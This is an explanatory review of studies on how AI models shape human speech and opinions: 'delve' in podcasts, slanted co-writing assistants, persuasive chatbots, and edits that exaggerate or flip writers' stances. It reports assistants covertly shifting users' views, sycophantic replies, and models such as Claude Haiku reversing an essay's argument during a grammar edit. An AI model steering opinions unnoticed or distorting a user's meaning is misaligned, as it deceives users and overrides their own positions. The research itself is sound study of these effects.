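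A change in the models would explain why speakers returned to their old habits, but not why their usage fell below its earlier level. Deliberate avoidance would explain that further drop. In the sample of all categories, "delve" did not clearly rise before dropping 35% below its control, so some people may have stopped using the word without first using it more. The evidence for this is thin, because that sample is the only one whose interval excludes zero, and a control fitted to the years before 2023 becomes less trustworthy the further it is projected past them.

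### Marker words against their synonyms

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) used a simpler design in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collecting 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts popular in the United States, most of them about science and technology. About half the words date from before 2022 and half from 2023–2025, with the same number of episodes per podcast in each period. They looked for 34 marker words that had become more common in writing. Fourteen of these, including the verb "underscore", never occurred in the podcasts, a sign that this vocabulary is uncommon in ordinary conversation.

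The researchers compared the other 20 marker words with 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". If podcasters had simply become more formal, they should have used the synonyms more often too. Use of the marker words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of the synonyms rose by about 3%, which is within the range of chance.

The results for individual words are much less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" both rose by 140%, "strategically" by 88%, "align" by 37% and "significant" by 17%, and these were the only statistically significant increases. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from Yakura and colleagues, but it was used so rarely that chance could explain the increase. "Pivotal" and "comprehend" barely changed. "Crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%, both statistically significant decreases, although "realm" is one of the best-known signs of ChatGPT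 in writing.

In total, 14 words rose and 6 fell. A fair coin tossed twenty times gives a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the overall result depends on how the researchers weighted the words. The counts are also small. For example, "boast" went from about 9 uses to about 23. The number of episodes per podcast stayed equal, but their length did not. Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, so any expression that Fridman or his guests favour would appear to be spreading. The study supports a moderate rise in the words as a group, but provides little evidence about any one of them.

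### Other explanations for the rise

Scripted speech remains the most serious alternative explanation, even for podcasts. The program used to judge spontaneity processed only the middle 12 minutes or so of each episode, whereas the transcribed episodes averaged 54 minutes. Hosts often write their introductions and advertisements in advance, and a chatbot drafting an introduction could easily promise to "delve into" the week's topic. In the older recordings that Anderson and colleagues collected, "delve" came up about once every 20 episodes. At that rate, a 44% increase means roughly two more episodes in every hundred, so a small number of scripted introductions could produce it. Yakura and colleagues found the same increase after removing the ten shows that used "delve" most, so a few hosts are not responsible, but written introductions across many shows could be. Counting "delve" separately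 in episode openings and in conversation would help to settle this.

Some marker words were also becoming more common before 2022. Anderson and colleagues say that models may have amplified this existing trend. They compare only two periods, so they cannot tell a steady rise from a sudden one. Yakura and colleagues can distinguish the two because their controls follow each word's earlier trend. They also moved the assumed release date back month by month and recalculated the average change for the 36 words. None of the 28 earlier dates they could test gave as large an acceleration as the real one, which is good evidence that the change began around the time of ChatGPT's release.

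What people talked about also changed in the same period. When Yakura and colleagues searched for the words whose trend changed most, without using the GPT scores, "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus" fell most steeply, while "gpu" and "python" rose. Choosing words by how models edit text avoids most of these topic effects, but not all. Anderson and colleagues suspect that "align" rose because their podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values.

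Changes in what podcasters discuss can also distort the control. "Dose" makes up a fifth of the blend for "delve", and podcasters presumably said it often during the vaccination campaigns and less often afterwards, which would lower the control and make "delve" appear to rise. The researchers also tried weighting all 100 comparison words by how closely they had tracked "delve". In that version, only three of the 100 departed from their controls as sharply as "delve" did, so the result is a little weaker but does not depend on "dose".

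The choice of words could also bias the results. Yakura began with a word that already seemed to be rising, but the average for the other 35 words is nearly as high. Anderson and colleagues' study is more vulnerable to this bias because they chose words that had risen in writing, and a word that is in fashion for any reason will tend to rise in speech too. Words with several senses can distort the counts. A raw count of "swift" includes Taylor Swift and a programming language, so Yakura and colleagues had a language model check each occurrence and discard the irrelevant ones.

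### From a chatbot to a speaker

Neither collection records which speakers use a chatbot, and a host may have picked up "delve" from a guest. The causal claim could still hold, since the release of ChatGPT would still have changed how people talk. But the podcasts can't show that using a model changes the user's own speech.

Yakura and colleagues tested that directly with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described a picture, and the player picked it out of six and then described it aloud. For nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair", the researchers randomly assigned which word the chatbot would use. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures for an imaginary future player. They used the chatbot's words 36 percentage points more often than the alternatives. In a final task, they chose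 between the two words in each pair and picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Random assignment rules out topics, earlier trends and scripts as explanations, so a short exchange with a chatbot can change the words people say next. Talking with a human partner has a similar-sized effect. The players had said many of these words aloud during the game, and may have expected the next player to find the same labels useful. The test came minutes after the conversation and involved everyday words that are easy to swap. To produce the rise in the podcasts, speakers would have to keep using "delve" for months, in conversations with people who never played the game.

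## Experiments on users' opinions

Many people care about the death penalty or how schools test children, so their views on these subjects should be harder to change than the word choices in Yakura and colleagues' guessing game, where players had no stake in whether to call something a cup or a mug. An essay written with a model's help is poor evidence that the writer's views have changed, because the model may have supplied the argument. Researchers therefore have some people write or talk with a model that favours one side, have others do without it, and then ask everyone for their opinions.

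### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment of this kind on a public issue, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They showed 1,506 people in the United States a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and asked for a reply of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that opposed it. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the text editor requested a continuation from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and displayed it in grey, letter by letter. The writer could press the tab key to accept the next word.

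The software slanted the suggestions by placing a hidden request to explain why social media is good (or bad) in front of participants' text before sending it to GPT-3. With this request alone, the suggestions still tended to support the other side when writers argued firmly for it, so the software repeated the request just before their latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its completions of sentences that writers had begun.

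Independent judges then read each sentence of the replies. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most towards the assistant's view. But those who spent four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, also shifted significantly, and participants accepted only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model.

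In the survey that followed, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size was *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by Cohen's convention. The replies had shifted by about *d* = 0.5, more than twice as much as the opinions. Measurement may explain part of that gap, because a single survey question is noisier than an average over several sentences, and noise makes *d* smaller. Even so, inferring the writers' opinions from their replies would probably have overestimated the change.

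Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it. These recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant, which suggests that some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it had been. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups valid, but the experiment can't show how much any individual's opinion changed.

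### Earlier baselines and a static list

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed that problem in the second of two experiments, which together involved 2,582 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

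In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone later rated their position on a five-point scale, among questions on unrelated topics that disguised the purpose of the study.

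People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than those who had written alone. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this would be a *d* of about 0.4, roughly twice the effect for social media. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so reading the arguments cannot explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to put its viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but repetition and timing could also explain some of the difference between the list and the assistant. The list group read the arguments once before starting, while the assistant group saw them repeatedly, as they were deciding what to write next.

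About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. Because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may differ from the people who wrote alone. But in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing included a larger share of opponents of testing than the control group did. That would have pulled their average away from the assistant's side, which makes the shift toward it more convincing.

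The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who had the assistant shifted toward the positions it suggested, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

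This is stronger evidence than the social media experiment because an opinion recorded weeks before the essay can't be influenced by it, as a later recollection can. Most American adults have also heard arguments about the death penalty for years, whereas many people form an answer to "is social media good for society?" on the spot.

### Warnings

Few participants noticed the slant. About three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. In the social media experiment, 30% of people whose view the assistant contradicted called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose view it supported. Only about a fifth of those it contradicted thought it had influenced them.

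Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, as similar warnings have done with misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that an intervention might have to appear alongside the suggestions as people read them.

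Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people had three-round conversations with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot's persuasive effect was 28% smaller when people saw a short warning that it was biased against their party. Unlike a general notice of bias, this warning specified the direction of the bias, which gave people a reason to argue back. They could also see that the chatbot disagreed with them, whereas someone accepting an autocomplete suggestion may not see it as an argument.

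*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an assistant's suggestions when they knew about its potential values. However, that experiment measured reliance rather than changes in opinion, and in the standardized testing experiment opinions shifted even when people accepted no suggestions. A warning that leads people to accept fewer suggestions may therefore leave much of the assistant's influence on their views in place.

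### The ideas that writers develop

People who accept none of an assistant's suggestions may still write about the topics in them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them over a replay of the session, pausing at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking. They also took the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment and used a language model to sort the suggestions and the text into twenty topics.

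In the interviews, writers said suggestions appeared while they were still working out what to say, so they stopped composing and checked whether they agreed. One participant, a trained writer, began typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. Most participants accepted a sentence if it broadly matched their view, or simply didn't contradict it, and then reworded it or added an example from their own life. For instance, one person accepted a sentence saying that "overall" social media is good for society and then deleted "overall", which weakened the claim but kept its subject.

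Another participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The writer agreed to this change of framing at every step. Participants said they felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered them.

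The logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied a person's odds of writing about it by 3.97. If 20% of people would have mentioned loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, that factor would raise the share to about 50%. For only the words that people typed themselves, the factor was 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

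These factors probably overstate the influence, because GPT-3 was continuing the writer's own text. Someone who had already started writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness, and the calculation would count this as the suggestions' influence. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. Comparing the groups is a better test, because the researchers assigned the favourable and critical assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. The suggestions therefore changed what people wrote about, even if the factor of 3.97 is too high.

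People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent much of the session reading suggestions. Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's influence to agenda-setting, the finding in media research that news coverage affects which issues people consider important, whether or not it changes their position on them.

A change of topic can also affect survey answers. To say whether social media is "good for society", people have to decide what counts. Someone who has just written about teenage loneliness may give it more weight than someone who has written about distant relatives, even if both have the same beliefs about how social media affects teenagers and families. A lower rating might then reflect what the person had just been thinking about more than a settled change of opinion. Questions such as whether the death penalty should be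 illegal leave less room for this, which is another reason to give more weight to the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

### Why writing might change an opinion

Williams-Ceci named three possible mechanisms to Dolan, all from older psychological research on how writing affects attitudes. In the town with the water bills, for example, a resident who mildly opposes meters might be writing a letter and accept a suggested sentence saying that meters reward households that save water.

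According to cognitive dissonance theory, she feels uncomfortable because her letter conflicts with her opinion. Nobody forced her to write it, so she can't blame anyone else, and the easiest way to remove the conflict is to become more favourable to meters. According to self-perception theory, she need not feel any discomfort. When she fills in the questionnaire, she works out her opinion partly from what she has done, as an observer would, and concludes that she must quite like meters. The third possibility is biased scanning. The suggestion led her to think about careful households and not about large families, so the arguments for meters are the ones she remembers when she fills in the questionnaire.

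Dissonance should produce the largest shifts in people who wrote something they disagreed with. Self-perception should have the most effect on people whose opinions were weak to begin with, because they have little else from which to infer what they think. Biased scanning requires only that the suggestions directed people's thoughts, whether or not people disagreed with what they wrote or accepted the suggestions. Its effect should fade as other arguments come back to mind.

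The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning best. It does not rule out the other two explanations, since those people may have written more favourable sentences of their own after reading the suggestions. The interviews count somewhat against dissonance, because writers mostly accepted sentences they already agreed with, or at least did not disagree with, so they had little conflict to resolve. However, all 19 interviewees had volunteered to discuss their writing, and people are not always good at reporting why they did something.

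Jakesch and colleagues considered two further explanations. Participants may have learned something from the suggestions, or they may have deferred to an assistant that most of them believed was an expert. The researchers argue against the first explanation on the grounds that writers favoured the assistant's side from their opening sentence, whereas new arguments should persuade people gradually. But the assistant offered arguments from the start, so the opening sentence could already contain one, which weakens this argument. The list of arguments in the standardized testing experiment is a better test, and it suggests that information explains some but not all of the shift. Participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to defer to the assistant.

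None of the experiments was designed to separate these mechanisms, as Williams-Ceci concedes. If biased scanning is the main cause, writers could protect themselves by noting down their own arguments before turning on the assistant. Mor Naaman, a co-author of all three co-writing studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. It is not known whether this habit protects anyone's opinions, but it would be easy to test.

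### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot can persuade people openly, by answering their objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a model that was trying to change their minds. Conversations changed opinions more than a single message from the same model did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points and the models by 13.9.

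The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across the different kinds of persuader, the size of the effect closely tracked the number of claims, and tracked the number of accurate claims less well. A writing assistant that offers 24 words at a time can hardly work this way, so the success of persuasive chatbots doesn't explain the results from co-writing.

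These models were instructed to persuade, unlike most chatbots in ordinary use. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested the difference directly by having American voters discuss a policy issue with a model that was either told to argue for one side or given no further instruction. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, came closer to everyday use in a study of 616 people in Britain. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. GPT-4o had either no assigned position or an instruction to maintain that feminism has gone too far or not far enough, but it was never instructed to persuade.

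| Experiment | Instruction to the model | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Aldahoul and colleagues | No side to argue | None detected |
| Frantzi and colleagues | No position assigned | 0.37 points toward "not far enough" on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points toward "too far" |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points toward "not far enough" |
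| Aldahoul and colleagues | Argue one side | Over 10 percentage points more than without the instruction |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade by giving information | 13.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |

Averaged over all conversations, people in the American experiment moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's measured political position, but this shift came entirely from the conversations with an instruction to argue. Without the instruction, the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. This is stronger evidence against an effect than a small study's failure to find one.

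The shift that GPT-4o produced without an assigned position is harder to interpret. Britons disagree about feminism, but supporting women's equality is the socially approved answer, and talking to any polite partner for ten minutes might make people slightly more inclined to give it. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's influence from this pressure. Comparison with the control group cannot separate them either, because its members spoke only briefly and had no conversation partner. Still, GPT-4o brought up facts or examples that the user had not mentioned in 73% of these conversations, so it could have influenced users without being told to.

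GPT-4o also argued the two positions differently. When it argued that feminism has gone too far, it hedged more, changed the subject more often and addressed the reasoning of only about a quarter of the users who disagreed, compared with 83% when it argued the opposite. This could explain why the opposite position moved people more than twice as far, although there may just be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far.

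Sycophancy does not seem to have caused the shifts. A second model judged that GPT-4o had been sycophantic, affirming users without really challenging them, in 98% of the conversations where it had no assigned position. Users who received sycophantic replies rated the chatbot as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other users' did. People are therefore poor judges of whether a chatbot has persuaded them, as they were with the writing assistants.

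In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants use a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides. Participants who had the opposing chatbot were the most likely to change their initial opinion, but the size of that difference is very uncertain because so few people were split among three chatbots. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them later used more agreeable language with their human partner, which suggests that a chatbot's manner may carry over into conversations between people.

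### Slanted models, paid participants and demand effects

In every co-writing experiment described here, the researchers slanted the model on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to find out what such models could do. Ordinary assistants also have leanings, even when nobody intends them to, but usually weaker and less consistent ones than a model secretly instructed to support one side in every sentence. The experiments show that an assistant can shift opinions, and that a company or government could exploit this without most users noticing. They don't show how much an assistant shifts its users' opinions when nobody has slanted it on purpose, and the null result from Aldahoul and colleagues is a reason not to assume the effect is large.

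The evidence on co-writing also comes from a small group of researchers. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, and *Reactive Writers* uses logs from the first experiment, so it is not an independent replication. A study by another team, with different software and topics, would add more than another experiment on the same platform.

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers from online panels. Those in the social media experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes, which gave them a reason to finish quickly and accept whatever the assistant offered. Someone writing to a newspaper about their own water bill has more at stake and might resist its suggestions more, though people who write dozens of emails a day are also in a hurry. Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations like theirs, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside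 a paid survey.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the social media experiment, about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked about the purpose of the study, too few to produce the whole shift unless they changed their answers a great deal. The warnings that the suggestions were biased also made no measurable difference to the size of the shift, even though they revealed much of what the study was about. If participants had been adjusting their answers to suit the researchers, the warnings should have changed it.

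### How long the changes last

Neither co-writing experiment measured opinions again after the day of the task. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured baseline opinions weeks before the task, but its final survey came directly after the essay. Participants may have returned to their earlier opinions by the next morning, as biased scanning would predict.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained one month after the conversations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks, but it had only about fifty participants.

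The longest follow-up is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The models had also persuaded people to give more to charity than professional fundraisers had, but four and a half months later neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

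About a seventh of the effect remained after ten months, so most of the fading probably happens early, and a small part of the change lasts. If the effect had lost 60% of its size every month, less than a thousandth would have remained. The comparison is rough because the one-month figure comes from a different experiment with a different mix of models. The lasting part is hard to attribute to demand effects, since few people would remember for most of a year what a researcher seemed to want.

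Models that were trying hard to persuade had an initial effect of almost 13 points, of which 1.9 points remained. If the smaller shifts from co-writing fade at the same rate, co-writing a single essay would have almost no lasting effect. Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election result. However, the shift would have to last until polling day or happen shortly before it.

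Almost all the available experiments measure a single encounter, so they do not show what happens to people who use an assistant every day. Each new session might renew the shift before it fades, add to it, or have less effect as people get used to the suggestions. *Talk2AI* (2026) begins to measure repeated exposure with a dataset of people who discussed the same topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model over four weeks. No comparable record exists for people who write with an assistant week after week.

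## How ordinary AI editing alters a writer's stated position

People who ask an assistant to edit a letter have usually made up their minds already and, unlike in the co-writing experiments, nobody has told the assistant to take a side. The largest study of such editing is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,939 people in the UK wrote about politics with and without a commercial chatbot. Another 11,091 people, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the results.

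### Readers' impressions of the writers

In the main study, each of 1,501 writers responded to three political propositions from a list of 100, such as that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccination for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, noted at least two reasons and expanded these into a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph for them based on their rating, their list of reasons or their whole paragraph, with the input assigned at random. The researchers then asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and to choose between it and their own.

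The writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and their edits were usually small. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases and preferred their own in about 16%. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience can't explain this preference. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

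About ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 attributes of the text and its author. The main comparison leaves out AI paragraphs that writers had rejected in favour of their own, since people would be unlikely to send those. On a 100-point scale, readers rated writers who used AI as 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident and slightly less open to changing their minds. They also rated these writers as more optimistic, less angry and better educated, and their paragraphs as 23.4 points more informative. The change in confidence is about a third of a standard deviation, which is between small and medium by Cohen's convention. The three models had similar effects on nearly every attribute.

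The ratings changed less when the model started from a complete paragraph. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and 10.2 when it received the reasons. It was 6.0 points when the researchers asked the model to "improve" a complete paragraph, and 4.8 when they asked it to "rewrite" one. A large change is unsurprising when the model receives only a rating, such as 80 out of 100 for agreement, because it has to invent the whole argument. These averages include clarity and relevance, which writers presumably wanted the model to change.

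Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers' views with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate overall. Better expression therefore does not explain all of the shift toward more extreme impressions. It could explain some of it, because readers may place a writer with strong views near the middle of the scale when the paragraph is muddled, and clearer prose would correct that mistake. Readers did tend to rate clear writers as more extreme (a correlation of 0.52).

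### Disclaimers, instructions and reranking

Writers did not want to seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this effect at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. To test whether writers had accepted the AI paragraphs because they did not know about the effect, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. They showed some of them a disclaimer, once before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose a version. One disclaimer warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. None of the disclaimers reliably changed how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

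The researchers' conclusion that ignorance is unlikely to be the explanation goes a little too far, because writers can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still fail to notice it in the paragraph in front of them. A difference of a few points is visible in the average of thousands of ratings, but a single writer has only their own reading to go by. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings about a slanted assistant, which were similarly general, also failed.

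The next experiment, with 769 writers, tested a way to change the text itself. It used only lists of reasons as input because these had shown the largest effect on extremity. Without any intervention, AI made these writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, which included a description of the problem, reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

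The other method, reranking, worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two programs, one to predict from a writer's list of reasons how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem, and one to predict how extreme an AI draft would seem. The chatbot then produced several drafts, and the software selected the one whose predicted rating was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph, penalizing exaggeration more than understatement. This cut the polarizing effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

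Writers preferred the AI version 48.8% of the time with reranking, compared with 58.9% without it. Reranking also reduced the gains in confidence and clarity, which writers had welcomed, by about 27% each. Readers tended to rate confident paragraphs as more extreme (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.60), so it is hard to remove one quality and keep the other. A company that trains its models on users' preferences would therefore have some reason to leave the exaggeration in. Röttger and colleagues suspect that preference training caused the exaggeration, though they did not test this.

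### The essays about money and happiness

The essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues seems to point the other way. Participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the assistant, GPT-4o-mini, than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written alone were neutral (an invented figure), about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be. The result does not mean that 70% of essays lost their position, although a phrase in the paper's introduction suggests it does.

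The researchers counted participants as light users if they reported generating less than 40% of their text with the model and their chat logs were consistent with that. The other 27 people with access chose to use the model heavily, so only the comparison between all 55 people with access and the 45 without is randomized. If the light users' essays were as neutral as the control group's, the increase for everyone with access would be about 34%. That is half the headline figure and would be much harder to distinguish from chance in a sample of 100.

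Another model, GPT-4o, labelled the essays' stances. It is probably adequate for separating "yes", "no" and "it depends", but an essay such as "money helps, up to a point" could be labelled either "yes" or "it depends". One light user asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness. The reply called the relationship "complex and multifaceted", then listed ways in which money helps. The participant used several of these arguments, about basic needs, travel and freedom, in an essay concluding that money can certainly lead to happiness, though only alongside things such as a good family. A heavy user who pasted the same reply would have submitted a neutral essay.

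Compared with the control group, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Similarly, the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues preferred paragraphs with effects they said they disliked.

### Edits of essays from 2021

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people could avoid these problems by writing the whole text first and using a model only to revise it. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

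The students' revisions shifted their essays slightly and in many directions in the space of text embeddings, while the models' revisions made larger shifts, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary and removed many first-person pronouns, so arguments from personal experience tended to become impersonal.

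Some edits changed the writer's argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. When revising for grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence contradicts the student's reasoning and barely makes sense.

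Abdulhai and colleagues report that even "minimal" edits caused large shifts, but the instruction for those edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Few people who wanted minimal changes would ask for a rewrite. The instruction to revise the essay for grammar is a better test. With one of the embedding programs, the average shift for GPT-5-mini under that instruction was 0.042 when it also received the expert's comments and 0.013 when it did not. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that followed them would have to change the content. Asking for grammar corrections alone seems fairly safe, though evidently not always.

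The comments can't explain the whole difference between models and people, because the students had received them too. But revising an essay takes far more effort for a student than for a model, and some of the students may have made small changes because they wanted to be finished.

The paper also claims that the models moved essays toward support for self-driving cars. This claim is based on a reading of examples, which are mixed. One draft listed four arguments for the cars and four against, then concluded that the benefits were greater. GPT-5-mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed regulation, which made the essay more one-sided. Gemini, asked to expand an enthusiastic introduction, ended it on the cars' "complex dual potential", which is more neutral than the student's version.

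### Directional bias

To find out whether editing favours one side, researchers have to score a text's position before and after. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models and 13 contested topics in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They used tweets from a 2016 collection and single-sentence arguments from the web, all of which people had already labelled as for or against something. They asked the models to improve the tweets, make them more engaging or polish them, and to turn the arguments into posts. Every request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

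Each text received a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The change is the edited version's score minus the original's. The directional bias for a topic is the average change over a sample with equal numbers of texts for and against.

This measures something different from extremity. Suppose that a letter opposing water meters scores 0.2 and a letter supporting them scores 0.8. Editing could have any of these effects:

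- The scores become 0.3 and 0.9. Both letters have moved toward meters, so the directional bias is 0.1. On average they are no more extreme than before.
- The scores become 0.1 and 0.9. Both letters are more extreme, but the changes cancel out and the directional bias is zero.
- The scores become 0.4 and 0.6. Both letters are more neutral, again with no directional bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found a directional bias for almost every combination of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, made tweets more favourable to five of the six topics in the Twitter collection, including feminism, abortion and the acknowledgement of climate change, and less favourable to the sixth, atheism.

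The main analysis excludes edits that flipped a text's position, because a user would probably not post them. These flips were common, and most went in the direction of the bias. The table shows the share of texts that flipped for tweets about feminism and for posts based on arguments about the death penalty.

| Model | Feminism: against to for | Feminism: for to against | Death penalty: for to against | Death penalty: against to for |
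|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 0.4% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 1.2% | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.0% | 0.3% | 20.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7% | 1.2% | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.7% | 1.1% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 1.3% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
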